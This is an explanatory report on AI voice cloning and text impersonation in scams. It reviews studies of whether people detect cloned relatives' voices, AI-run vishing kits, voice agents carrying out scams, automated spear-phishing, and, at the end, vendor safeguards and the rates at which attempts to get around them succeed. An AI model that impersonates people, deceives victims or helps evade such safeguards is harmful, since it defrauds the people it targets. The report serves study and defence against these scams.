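Short training has not helped listeners much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 30 people judge whether Mandarin sentences were human or AI speech, before and after listening to about 12 minutes of labelled examples. They got slightly better at telling the two apart, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

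After training, the listeners did become more willing to answer "AI". Two thirds of the training clips were AI-generated, so they may simply have learned to expect more fakes. But recordings of their brain activity after training showed different responses to human and AI speech, so they may have been picking up differences that they couldn't yet use to tell the two apart.

Practice with feedback may work a little better. Müller and Choong's game revealed the answer after every clip. Players were 67% accurate in their first five rounds, and those who had played more than 15 rounds were 71% accurate. Accuracy levelled off after about 20 rounds. Some of the gain may not come from practice, because less successful players may have quit earlier.

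Listeners also have trouble knowing what to listen for. Many of those in Barrington and colleagues' study relied on background noise, but the noise had no significant effect on accuracy. Many also relied on breathing, and the least accurate listeners did so more than the most accurate. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking open-ended questions to keep the caller talking, since people did better with long, spontaneous speech. They have not tested this advice on live calls.

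### What "it sounds fake" is worth

Suppose one call in 1,000 uses a fake voice, a figure chosen to make the arithmetic easy and not an estimate. Suppose also that you are as accurate as the players in Müller and Choong's game, who recognised 71.2% of fakes and wrongly called 35.9% of real voices fake.

Out of 100,000 calls, 100 would be fake, and you would flag 71 of them. You would also flag about 35,900 of the 99,900 real calls. The chance that a call which sounds fake really is fake would be

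$$\frac{0.712 \times 0.001}{0.712 \times 0.001 + 0.359 \times 0.999} \approx 0.002$$

or about 0.2%. Your suspicion would have doubled the probability from 0.1%, but about 500 out of every 501 or so flagged calls would still be genuine.

Software is more accurate than listeners, but it has the same problem. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time. If it were equally accurate on real and fake voices, only about 1.7% of the calls it flagged would be fake. Its accuracy was lower on some newer types of system, at about 84% for speech from models like VALL-E. Detectors tend to be even less accurate on systems they were not trained to recognise.

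The chance that a call is fake before the listener judges the voice matters more than how the voice sounds. A call from an unknown number, in which a relative urgently needs money, is far more suspicious than an ordinary call. If half of such calls used a fake voice, one that sounded fake would be fake about 66% of the time, and one that sounded real would still be fake about 31% of the time. At those odds, a convincing voice isn't enough reason to send money before checking in a way that doesn't depend on the voice, such as calling the relative back or asking for a code word.

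## Calls in a relative's voice: recognition and willingness to comply

Nearly all the listeners in the last section were judging strangers or public figures. If a scam call uses your sister's voice, you have heard the real one for thousands of hours and in many moods. That familiarity might make a copy easier to reject, but it might also make you more likely to excuse its flaws, since people who know a voice well are used to hearing it change.

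Few researchers have tried to find out which effect is stronger. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, reviewed 12 papers on how well people tell real speech from fake. They list only two that studied the effect of knowing the speaker's voice, and mention one more in which the participants knew the speaker.

### Clones of people the listener knows

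The study closest to a real family scam is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), presented at the New Security Paradigms Workshop. Its 14 participants were seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair volunteered their voice for cloning, and the other received a scam call in that voice, which appeared to come from a number they trusted.

The researchers then looked for common themes in how participants experienced the call, and concluded that the combination of voice and number was highly persuasive and could get people to do what the scammer asked. Both the people who received the calls and those who had lent their voices thought the scam would work especially well in a family emergency, such as a car accident or an arrest.

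Seven calls are too few to show how often such a scam would succeed. Even if all seven people had complied, the 95% interval for the true success rate would have started at about 59%. The researchers wanted to learn what it is like to receive such a call, which is a reasonable use of a small study, but their word "persuasive" is not supported by a success rate.

The study also can't separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the caller's number. When your phone shows your brother's name, you are almost certain it is him before you hear a voice. The cloned voice then only has to avoid raising doubts, which is much easier than convincing you without that cue. The same clone might be much less convincing from an unknown number.

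*Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (Barnekow, Binder and colleagues, 2021), a larger but older study, tested a familiar voice but did not simulate a scam. The researchers cloned the voice of a professor at their university and surveyed 102 people who, according to Gohsen and colleagues, knew the professor. On average, only 37% could tell the real voice from the fake.

That is below 50%, but guessing would not have produced 50% because the participants had five possible answers, from "real" to "fake", including "no idea". Some of the people who failed to tell the voices apart may have been unsure rather than fooled. Students also know a professor mostly from lectures, so their familiarity is narrower than that of relatives.

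Cloning took far more effort at the time. Barnekow and colleagues also copied the voice of Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, using different amounts of her recorded speech. Ten hours produced a voice almost indistinguishable from hers. With two hours, about half the sentences were obviously artificial, and with one hour the results were unusable. Training the full set of models took eight or nine days on a high-end graphics card.

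This method needed ten hours of clear speech, which most people have never posted, so a scammer could have used it to copy a politician but probably not your son. Newer systems need only a few seconds of audio, so most people no longer have that protection. The study's age makes its findings more worrying, because many listeners failed to identify a clone made with tools that are now obsolete.

The results for celebrities conflict. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025) played real and cloned interview clips of Spanish celebrities to 28 native speakers. Accuracy was 76.7% when listeners said they knew the voice and 73.9% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers contrast this with a 2021 survey of 200 people by Wenger and colleagues, in which accuracy was about 80% for familiar voices and 50%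 for unfamiliar ones.

The Spanish study had at most 560 judgments of this kind (28 listeners and 20 clips). If half were of familiar voices, the margin of error on the difference would be about seven percentage points, so familiarity might still have given listeners an advantage of up to ten points. A thirty-point advantage, like the one in the earlier survey, looks unlikely. Older clones may have had faults that only people who knew the voice could hear, and newer ones may have fewer. López-Jareño and colleagues call for tests with the voices of friends and acquaintances, because those are the voices that matter in phone scams.

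### People recognise real voices they know very well

If familiarity doesn't help much against clones, poor memory for voices isn't the reason. For *Highly accurate and robust identity perception from personally familiar voices*, Kanber, Lavan and McGettigan recruited 16 couples who had been together for more than five years on average and talked to each other for about 35 hours a week. They recorded each person and later tested whether their partner could recognise them in difficult clips, some containing only a sound such as "um" or "mm" and others containing speech altered with software.

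For comparison, each participant also learned a stranger's voice in a session of five to ten minutes, and could then identify it about 81% of the time when choosing from three possible answers. Participants recognised their partner's voice much more accurately than the stranger's, even in the difficult clips. They also needed more convincing to say that a voice was their partner's than to say it was the stranger's.

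This suggests that a stranger who pretends to be your husband should usually fail if you are calm and can hear him clearly. But the other voices in the experiment belonged to real people who weren't trying to sound like the partner. A clone copies the features that listeners use to recognise someone, so a person who reliably rejects strangers' voices may still accept a clone.

Later work gives some reason to think a close relative might still notice a difference. Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025) found that people's brain responses vary more from clip to clip for a personally familiar voice than for a newly learned or unfamiliar one. They interpret this as a sign that long and varied experience gives listeners a more detailed picture of how that person speaks. A copy made from one short recording may miss some of that detail.

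The same experience could also help a scammer. When researchers ask people to sort varied recordings by speaker, those who don't know the voices tend to attribute one person's clips to several people. Those who know the voices rarely make this mistake, because they can accept that a person's voice varies from day to day. A mother who hears something odd in a clone of her daughter's voice may therefore put it down to fear, a cold or a bad line.

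Scam calls also make voices harder to recognise. *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices*, a review, reports that people are worse at identifying famous voices from shorter recordings. Filtering or disguising a familiar voice generally makes it harder to recognise. A phone line filters speech, and a few words spoken through tears are short and distorted. Even people who know a speaker find it harder to match that person's speech to their laughter, and crying may cause similar difficulty.

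### Friends find clones less appealing than strangers do

In an experiment reported in *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of adults who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people rated clones and real recordings of themselves and their friend for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance. For comparison, another 47 people who knew none of the speakers rated the same voices.

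The strangers tended to rate the clones above the real recordings, but the friends rated the clones as equally or less trustworthy, attractive and competent. The researchers suggest that cloning software may smooth out individual accents and styles, bringing a voice closer to what most people like. Friends, who know the original voice, may notice that something is missing.

Most studies of voice clones test listeners who don't know the speaker, so they may overestimate how much a family would trust one. But trust ratings don't measure whether people can detect a clone, and a friend who trusts one slightly less may still believe it. The friends also gave higher ratings to clones they thought sounded more like the speaker, so a scammer with a good copy would presumably lose much less trust than one with a bad copy.

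All of this evidence comes from only seven people who received a call, about a hundred who judged a 2021 clone of their professor, and a few dozen who rated or classified clips. It is enough to reject the idea that you would always know your own child's voice from a fake, but too little to show whether a clone would fool one parent in ten or nine in ten.

### Can an AI system carry on the conversation?

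A program can send thousands of phishing emails at once. Phone calls succeed more often, but each call occupies a human caller for as long as it lasts. An AI system that could do the talking would remove this limit.

Such a system can combine speech recognition software that turns the victim's words into text, a language model that writes a reply, and a synthetic voice that reads it aloud. Criminals can already get this as a package. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) describes Balonx, a phishing kit that the security company Group-IB analysed. One of its modules calls victims as Carolina, an invented bank representative, and a language model conducts the entire conversation.

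The kit uses commercial services, including ElevenLabs for the voice and GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024, so such scam calls don't require the most capable models. KnowBe4 and Group-IB both sell protection against fraud, which gives them a reason to publicise new threats. The kit's existence also doesn't show how often its calls succeed.

A scammer also has to use the information a victim reveals. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024), Fang, Bowman and Kang tested whether voice agents could carry out the actions required for scams that the Texas attorney general's office had listed as common. In a bank scam, for example, the agent has to obtain the victim's login details and one-time code, navigate the bank's website, and recover if it mishears a password.

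The researchers concluded that voice agents could perform common scams, but they deliberately did not study how an agent would persuade a victim that it was legitimate. The tests are therefore evidence about what happens once a victim believes the caller. They are also two years old, and agents have since become much better at using websites.

Impersonating a relative is harder than impersonating a bank clerk because the victim can ask about shared memories. A father can ask his supposed son about last Christmas, for example. Neither Balonx nor the voice-agent tests required the software to answer as someone the victim knew.

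Distress scams can avoid this problem by having the supposed relative speak only briefly. The victim hears a familiar-sounding cry for help, and then a supposed lawyer, police officer or kidnapper takes over. The victim has never met this second person, so they can't recognise the voice or test it with questions about a shared past. An AI system would have to imitate the relative for only a few seconds and could play a stranger for the rest of the call.

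### What 4,100 people said they would do

The best data on whether people would comply come from Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*. They recruited 4,100 people, representative of American adults who use the internet, and randomly assigned each to one of 37 conditions. Each participant heard a recording of one scam call, or read a transcript of one, then rated the caller on five-point scales and said whether they would comply.

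The recordings covered five scenarios, which were a problem with a MasterCard account, a problem with a Gmail account, a request for a donation, a situation involving the police and a grandmother, and a sister in distress, played by a cloned voice. The six AI voice systems were Llama Full Duplex, Sesame, Gemini, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, Play.AI and ElevenLabs. The researchers also made human recordings for comparison. Four of the eight authors work at Meta, which makes Llama, but participants found Llama's voice less humanlike than Sesame's.

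Across all five scenarios, 16.5% of participants said they would comply or were unsure. The share was highest, at 36.1%, in the condition where a sister in distress called in a voice cloned with ElevenLabs.

Heiding and colleagues compare the scenarios using odds, which are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening. The odds of compliance with the sister scam were 5.33 times those for the MasterCard scam. This does not mean that people were 5.33 times as likely to comply. A rate of 36.1% corresponds to odds of 0.361 ÷ 0.639, or about 0.565. Dividing by 5.33 gives odds of 0.106 for the MasterCard scam, which is a rate of

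$$\frac{0.106}{1 + 0.106} \approx 9.6\%$$

People were therefore a little under four times as likely to comply with the sister's request as with MasterCard's. The same method gives approximate rates for the other scenarios:

| Scenario | Odds compared with MasterCard | Approximate rate of "yes" or "unsure" |
|---|---|---|
| MasterCard account | 1 | 10% |
| Gmail account | No significant difference | Similar to MasterCard |
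| Donation | About 3 | 24% |
| Police and grandmother | 3.1 | 25% |
| Cloned sister in distress | 5.33 | 36% |

The sister scenario's 36.1% may not be due to the voice clone, because that scenario also had a different story. A human voice asking for a donation, with no clone and no relative, got 32.6%. If the participants were spread evenly, each condition had about 111 people, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The story and the way the caller tells it can evidently persuade many people without any impersonation.

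### Persuasive or humanlike?

Heiding and colleagues found that the best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the participant considered the caller, whether the participant believed the caller was a human or an AI system. How humanlike the voice sounded was a weaker predictor, although people who rated a caller highly on one scale tended to do so on the others too.

This fits the other results, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Asking listeners whether a caller was persuasive is close to asking whether the caller persuaded them, so the two answers would agree even if the voice had persuaded them. A stronger test would be to play the same script in several voices and measure whether compliance changed. The researchers did something like this for the MasterCard, Gmail and donation scams, using the same five AI voices for each. Some of the AI voices performed about as well as the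 human ones, and occasionally slightly better.

In recordings without a scam, participants rated only one standard AI voice, Sesame, as humanlike as a real person. A cloned ElevenLabs voice also matched the human rating. Ratings fell on every scale when the content was a scam, in both recordings and transcripts. Most of the extra suspicion therefore came from what the caller wanted rather than from flaws in the sound.

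Participants thought most callers were AI, whether they were or not. They correctly identified AI callers about 70% of the time, but recognised human callers as human only 24% to 46% of the time, depending on the recording. Müller and Choong found a weaker tendency of this kind in their listening game. People who often used AI systems were no better at identifying AI voices than people who never did.

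Twelve people also gave longer interviews. Several said the AI voice had made them suspicious, while the same words seemed less artificial in writing. The synthetic voice was a disadvantage to the scammer with these listeners, but twelve interviews are only enough to suggest what to test next.

### Why 36% is not a success rate

The 36% reported by Heiding and colleagues includes people who were unsure whether they would comply, so the share who would definitely have done what the caller asked is lower. This is one reason the results don't support a headline such as "AI voice scams fool one in three." In a real call, a scammer can keep pressing an unsure person until they pay, but that person can also hang up and call their relative to check.

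The number of people matters too. With about 111 participants in the condition, the 95% interval around 36.1% runs from about 27% to 45%.

The answers were also hypothetical. Participants may have said they would refuse a request that they would give in to if they believed a relative was in danger. They may also have said yes carelessly because they had no money at stake. The study can't show which error is larger, so the real compliance rate could be higher or lower.

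The cloned voice didn't belong to the participant's own sister, so participants had to imagine the relationship, which probably made the call less frightening than a real one. On the other hand, they had no memory of the sister's real voice to compare it with, and strangers tend to find a cloned voice more trustworthy than the speaker's friends do. The target of a real call might also know where her sister is, and so recognise the call as fake without analysing the voice.

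Finally, participants heard a recording and could not talk back. The caller therefore never had to answer an awkward question, but also couldn't respond to doubts or raise the pressure. The experiment measures how people react to a convincing opening, and provides little evidence about whether an AI system could keep up the deception for ten minutes.

Researchers can get closer to real behaviour by calling people who don't know they are in a study. Tu, Doupé and colleagues did this in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, running ten phishing experiments on 3,000 people at a university over one working week. How those people responded is better evidence of their behaviour than survey answers would be. But the calls didn't imitate relatives, and it would be hard to justify frightening thousands of unsuspecting people with a fake emergency in their child's voice. The evidence on calls from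 relatives so far comes from large studies of imagined calls and a very small study of realistic ones.

A frightened person is probably worse at spotting a fake voice, but the effect of panic is uncertain. Gohsen and colleagues tested a much milder burden. They had 30 people judge real and cloned voices of newsreaders while doing a simple memory task. The task did not generally make them less accurate, and they did better when they watched related news footage while listening. Neither condition resembles fear for a child, so the result mainly shows that a little distraction isn't enough to explain why people fall for these calls.

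### A reported case, and why a clone is hard to prove

In January 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, an American mother, received a call from someone who claimed to have kidnapped her daughter Brianna. According to Cloudwards' *Protecting Your Family from AI Voice Cloning Scams*, she heard screaming in the background and had no doubt it was Brianna. She recognised the way Brianna sobbed when terrified, and later told the US Senate that this sobbing was impossible to fake.

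Brianna was safe, asleep at a ski lodge, so someone had either faked the sobs or played sobs that DeStefano mistook for her daughter's. Her account is good evidence that a parent can be completely certain they are hearing their child and be wrong, but it doesn't establish that the caller used AI.

A voice clone is plausible, since the software is cheap and needs little audio. But screams and sobs are easy to produce without one. The caller could have used an actress, a recording of a stranger, or a real clip of the daughter from a video.

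People who can recognise their partner from an "um" should rarely mistake a stranger's cry for their own child's. But scammers can call many people, and the public hears mainly from those who believed the call. To use invented numbers, suppose a gang plays the same recording of a sobbing young woman to 10,000 households, and a quarter of them have a daughter of about the right age. If only 2% of those 2,500 families think they recognise her, 50 families will honestly report that they heard their daughter's voice. The other 9,950 households will hang up and have nothing to report. A method that almost always fails can therefore still produce many sincere accounts of a perfect imitation.

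Some details of a call make a cloned voice more likely. A stranger's sob can sound like many people's daughters, but several sentences in a distinctive accent, with the right nickname for the listener, are much harder to explain by luck. If the voice also answers unexpected questions, a person or a language model must be supplying the words in real time, and software is probably changing or generating the sound. However, victims who were terrified may not remember such details accurately, and someone who has since read about voice cloning may remember a closer likeness than they heard.

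A recording of the call would help, because experts could compare it with the relative's real voice and run detection software on it. But few people record their calls, and the software makes mistakes. The best evidence would be something the criminals have, such as a voice-cloning account that contains recordings of the daughter, but police can get that only if they find the caller.

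## Impersonating a particular person in writing

A text message has no voice to recognise, so the reader has to judge the sender by how they write and what they know. Criminals fooled families this way before language models existed. After Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie, he emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, recount that he copied her frequent use of semicolons. Forensic linguists later detected the impersonation because he used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose than she did.

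A linguist examining a text is much harder to fool than relatives who have no reason to be suspicious. Researchers have tested AI imitations on software and on people, and the results differ.

### How software recognises a writer

Authorship attribution means working out which of several candidates wrote a text, while authorship verification means deciding whether a particular person wrote it. Both rely on habits that writers barely notice, such as punctuation, favourite short phrases, and how often they use words like "but" and "of". Some programs count short runs of letters or words. Others first replace the nouns and verbs with grammatical labels, so that two texts don't look alike just because both are about football.

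Newer programs use a neural network that turns each text into a long list of numbers. Its developers train it on many people's writing until texts by the same person get similar lists. The program then measures how far apart two lists, *u* and *v*, are:

$$d = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

A distance of 0 means that the lists point in exactly the same direction. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) applied one of these programs to Amazon reviews of about 700 words. The average distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between two by different people. Gupta and Ishihara set the cutoff at 0.265, classing pairs below it as the work of one person. Some pairs fall on the wrong side of the cutoff, so the program makes mistakes even when no one is trying to deceive it.

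### Copying ordinary people

Much of the earlier research had models imitate novelists, politicians and celebrities. A model may have trained on a lot of a famous author's work, so a good imitation of that author is weak evidence that it could write like your brother. For most private people, the model has to work from whatever samples the user supplies.

Gupta and Ishihara gave six models three reviews by an ordinary customer and asked each for a new one in the same style. Gemini 3 Pro's reviews passed as the customer's own 32.5% of the time. The rate was 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, and zero for the other three models, including GPT-5.2. Even these figures may overstate the models' ability, because the researchers picked the 100 customers out of 2,144 with the most consistent style, and consistent writers were easier to imitate.

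Gemini did so well largely by copying. In its reviews, it repeated about 700 sentences from the samples word for word, even when instructed not to. The customers had repeated only 58 sentences between two sets of their own reviews. A linguist would call this plagiarism rather than imitation, but the distinction wouldn't matter to a scammer, because a sentence your brother really wrote may well sound like him.

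Zeng and Nini tested writing closer to what families exchange. They had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rewrite emails, text messages and tweets in the style of particular people, then ran six programs that check whether a given person wrote a text. The programs mostly rejected the imitations, and elaborate instructions worked no better than a one-sentence request. Some programs rejected AI imitations more reliably than they rejected texts written by another person. Zeng and Nini think this is partly because people repeat themselves, while GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the people it imitated.

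The programs were least confident about emails and most confident about tweets. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across more than 400 everyday authors. Models given five samples of someone's writing matched that person's style more closely in news articles and emails than in blogs and forum posts. More samples helped only a little. Messages between relatives are usually informal, so they are probably also harder to imitate.

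### What friends notice

People who know the writer are more relevant judges than strangers. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested several AI imitations built from ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Judges saw the volunteer's real answer to a question mixed in with the AI answers, and ranked them by how likely each was to be genuine. Five strangers, who had read only a basic profile of the volunteer, ranked some of the AI answers above the real ones. Seven acquaintances ranked the real answer first more often than they did any single imitation.

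The researchers built some imitations by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on the person's messages. Other imitations searched the person's old messages for relevant passages before each reply. Fine-tuning helped more with the style of everyday chat, while searching helped more with opinions and preferences. The best imitations used both methods.

In a larger test, *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 participants chatted by text instead of ranking answers. Each chat lasted three minutes and was with either someone they knew or an AI imitation of that person. Among models given only instructions, a sample conversation and stored facts, the best passed for the real person in 25% of chats. A small open-weight model, fine-tuned on the person's messages and given similar facts, passed in 44%. The fine-tuning cost less than $5 in computing.

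The real people passed in only 71% of chats, and participants took them for AI in the rest. Like the listeners in the voice studies, participants were watching for fakes. Questions about the other person's whereabouts or very recent events reliably exposed the imitations. An agent with web access could now look up the news, but it would still have to guess where the person is.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, first measured how well people could tell a friend from an impersonator without any AI involved. In each round, a participant chatted with two friends at once. One wrote as himself and the other pretended to be him, and the participant had to pick the real one. They discussed invented problems, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and the rules barred unrelated personal questions. Participants picked correctly in 17 of 30 rounds, barely better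 than chance. Those who picked wrongly were 72% confident on average.

The researchers then built an AI imitation of the lead author from his messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. His friends did not know that an AI was playing. In 7 of 10 rounds, they chose the AI over a human friend who was imitating him, but in 13 of 20 rounds they chose the real author over the AI. Neither result differs reliably from chance. Afterwards, 14 of the 20 friends told the researchers they had not suspected an AI.

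The imitation's weakness was that it exaggerated the author's style. It used too many emojis, opened three messages with "Yo bruh", and used one of the author's favourite phrases too early in the conversation. One friend became suspicious when he called the other player incompetent and got no reaction, because the real author would have argued back.

All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may imitate people better. But the imitations that people judged drew on a large archive of the person's private messages, which most scammers don't have. A criminal who has such an archive has probably broken into an account or a phone, and may be able to send messages from the person's real account. Recipients would then trust the messages mainly because of the familiar name, as with a spoofed caller ID.

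### Why a short message needs little style

The message "Hi Mum, I've dropped my phone, this is my new number", for example, is only eleven words long, so a mother has almost nothing to compare with her son's usual writing. Zeng and Nini's programs had hundreds of words to examine. The story about the dropped phone also explains why she doesn't recognise the number and why the conversation has no earlier messages.

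Forensic scientists weigh such evidence with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the wording would be from each possible sender:

$$\text{odds after reading} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{wording} \mid \text{relative})}{P(\text{wording} \mid \text{impostor})}$$

The game without AI gives a rough idea of how small this ratio can be when the impostor knows the person. Participants were right 17 times and wrong 13 times, a ratio of about 1.3. Suppose, for illustration, that only one in ten "new number" messages is genuine. If the writing seems right to the mother, the chance that it is her son rises from 10% to about 13%. Even at the top of the 95% interval for the participants' success rate, it would rise only to about 23%. The mother also has only one short text to judge, while the participants had ten minutes and two writers to compare.

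Personal facts can seem like much stronger evidence, but they are less reliable if software can search for them, because an impostor is then much more likely to know them. If the message mentions the dog by name or last week's trip to Leeds, the mother may assume that only her son could have written it. That was a fairly good assumption when a stranger needed half an hour of searching to learn such things.

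### How reliably AI gathers the facts

The best evidence on automated searching comes from *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues. Heiding also led the study of recorded scam calls in the last section. For this experiment, his team built a tool that used GPT-4o to search the web for a named person, read pages such as social media profiles and workplace sites, and write a profile of that person. It usually stopped after two to five sources.

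The profiles were accurate and detailed enough in 88% of cases. In another 8% the tool found the right person but little useful information, and in 4% it described somebody else. When two of the researchers did the same job by hand for four people, the searching took an average of 23 minutes per person.

The 88% probably overstates how well the tool would do on the general public. Participants had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which made them easy to identify even if they had common names. Most were also connected to universities, which tend to put their members' work online. A retired plumber with no social media accounts would be harder to profile. But GPT-4o is an old model, and a current agent would probably find more.

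The profiles also mainly covered people's work. A scammer posing as a grandson needs to know who the grandson is and what he calls his grandmother. A university's website is unlikely to include either fact, though a public birthday message on social media might reveal both. The experiment did not measure how often a tool can find such family details.

### The spear-phishing experiment

Heiding and colleagues then used the profiles to write emails. They randomly assigned 101 participants to four groups, each of which received a different type of email. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another 2024 model, wrote the AI emails. The intervals below reflect the small size of the groups, which had 24 to 26 people each.

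| Type of email | Clicked the link | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam (control) | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Written by human experts | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Written by AI | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| Written by AI, with human help | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The AI emails clearly did better than the spam. AI and human experts scored equally, but the groups were so small that the true click rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction.

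The human experts also had a different task. They wrote a broad invitation to join a research project, meant for people in many fields, while the AI system wrote a separate email for each person. By accident, 11 of the 24 expert emails displayed their link differently, and 72% of the people who got those emails clicked. That implies a click rate of about 38% for the other 13. The experiment therefore shows that AI can produce effective personalised emails for about four cents each, without anyone spending half an hour on each target, but it doesn't show that AI can match an expert who does spend that time.

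Human help made little difference. The researchers changed the text of about half the emails in that group, but three quarters of those edits were minor, such as replacing a word or two.

Participants' explanations support the idea that personal facts do much to make an email convincing. About 40% of participants in the AI groups said that the personal details had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group. Suspicious participants most often mentioned the sender's address. The tool wrote as invented senders, so nobody received an email that claimed to come from a friend or relative.

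The link led to a harmless survey, so the researchers also had no data on how many people who clicked would have entered a password or sent money. For their calculations they used figures from legitimate online marketing, where a typical 2.35% of clicks lead to a sale. At that rate, a 54% click rate would produce about 1.3 victims per 100 emails. Scams may do better or worse than adverts, so this only illustrates how far the number of victims can fall below the number of clicks.

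The participants had also agreed to receive what the researchers described as targeted marketing emails. Some may have clicked because they were expecting something from the study, and others may have read their email more carefully than usual.

### The Reuters test with older people

Most of those participants were students or worked at universities, while many scams target older people. In 2025 journalists worked with Heiding to test AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers in California. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* describes how reporters had chatbots write several dozen emails, then picked the nine that seemed most likely to work. One advertised an invented charity for lonely older people, and another advertised a discount programme.

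About 11% of the volunteers clicked. One of them, Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired doctor, clicked on the discount offer and couldn't explain why. "I don't really need a discount," he told Reuters. He had recently given his card details to a real scammer over a supposed delivery fee, and his bank had blocked the $200 charge.

Reuters compares the result with a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients send test scams to their own employees. Those emails succeeded 5.8% of the time. The comparison makes the AI emails look about twice as effective because it sets a share of people (11%) against a share of emails (5.8%). *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that the volunteers received up to three emails each, 268 in total, and that 12 of those emails worked, or 4.5%. That is slightly below Proofpoint's figure, a difference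 that chance could easily explain.

The two groups are too different to compare precisely, since one consists of employees and the other of older volunteers who knew they were in a study about email. The test shows that some older people will click on a scam written by a chatbot, but because no group received scam emails written by people, it does not show that the chatbot wrote a better scam than a criminal would have. Heiding and Lermen think the real danger may be greater, because the volunteers had reason to be careful.

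The university participants received emails about their own work, while the older volunteers received general offers with their name at the top. The two experiments therefore don't show that younger people are five times as easy to fool. Nobody has published a test of the personalised emails on older people.

### Would it work on the person's own family?

No published study seems to have sent unsuspecting people AI-written messages in a relative's style and measured what they did. Guo and colleagues excluded immediate relatives as judges, and Wellyanto and colleagues recruited friends.

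Shi and colleagues came closest to testing impersonation of relatives, because their participants included some siblings and other family members. They report that the imitations fooled some of these people too, but give no separate success rate for relatives. They also had a model write to a mother as her child, claiming to have been in a car accident and asking for help with more than $2,000 in medical bills. This showed that a model could write such a message using personal details, but they did not test whether real parents would pay.

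The results suggest that relatives who rarely text with the person being imitated might be the easiest to fool. Participants who often texted the person were better at spotting the imitation, while even siblings and friends struggled if they rarely exchanged messages. A grandmother who gets two texts a year from her grandson, for example, may have little idea how he writes, even if they are close.

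## Who can use these capabilities

AISI tested the models on Zero Energy with their safeguards off, so a ChatGPT subscriber does not get the hacking ability the test measured. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, note in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the public versions of American models have safeguards on.

### What the public versions hold back

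AI companies can't simply block every question about hacking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. The same request could come from a programmer who wants to fix them or a criminal who wants to exploit them.

Companies therefore combine several barriers. They train the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as one to steal credentials. Separate programs called classifiers filter out high-risk requests that the model might otherwise answer. Other software monitors accounts for patterns of misuse across many requests. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high-risk.

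Monitoring matters because people can try again after a refusal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra failed to refuse about one in twelve attempts to get around its cyber safeguards. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who made ten would have a better than even chance of getting at least one answer. But each attempt would also give OpenAI a reason to review the account.

In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI reports how often its models answered users with different levels of access who asked for advanced hacking help, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. Its Blue level is for most defensive work, and its Red level is for specialists authorised to develop exploits.

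| Access | Model | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| General public | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the filters but leaves the model's refusal training in place. Since the rate hardly changed, the training alone must have been enough to stop nearly all of these requests.

The 1.5% applies only to a set of requests that OpenAI chose from among the more dangerous ones. The examples it published ask for the attack openly, while the spies who misused Claude in 2025 disguised their requests. The figure is therefore good evidence that a casual user will be refused, but weaker evidence that a determined one will be.

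### Who gets the strongest models

According to The Indian Express' *Why, after warning over Mythos risk, Anthropic has launched a version*, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale in April 2026 because it feared that even people without much technical expertise could use it to find weaknesses in critical systems. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access, had grown from about 50 to roughly 200 organisations by June.

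That month Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Glasswing members got Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes as the same underlying model with safeguards lifted in some areas. The public therefore already has access to a model with expert hacking skills, and depends on Anthropic's safeguards to prevent people from using those skills.

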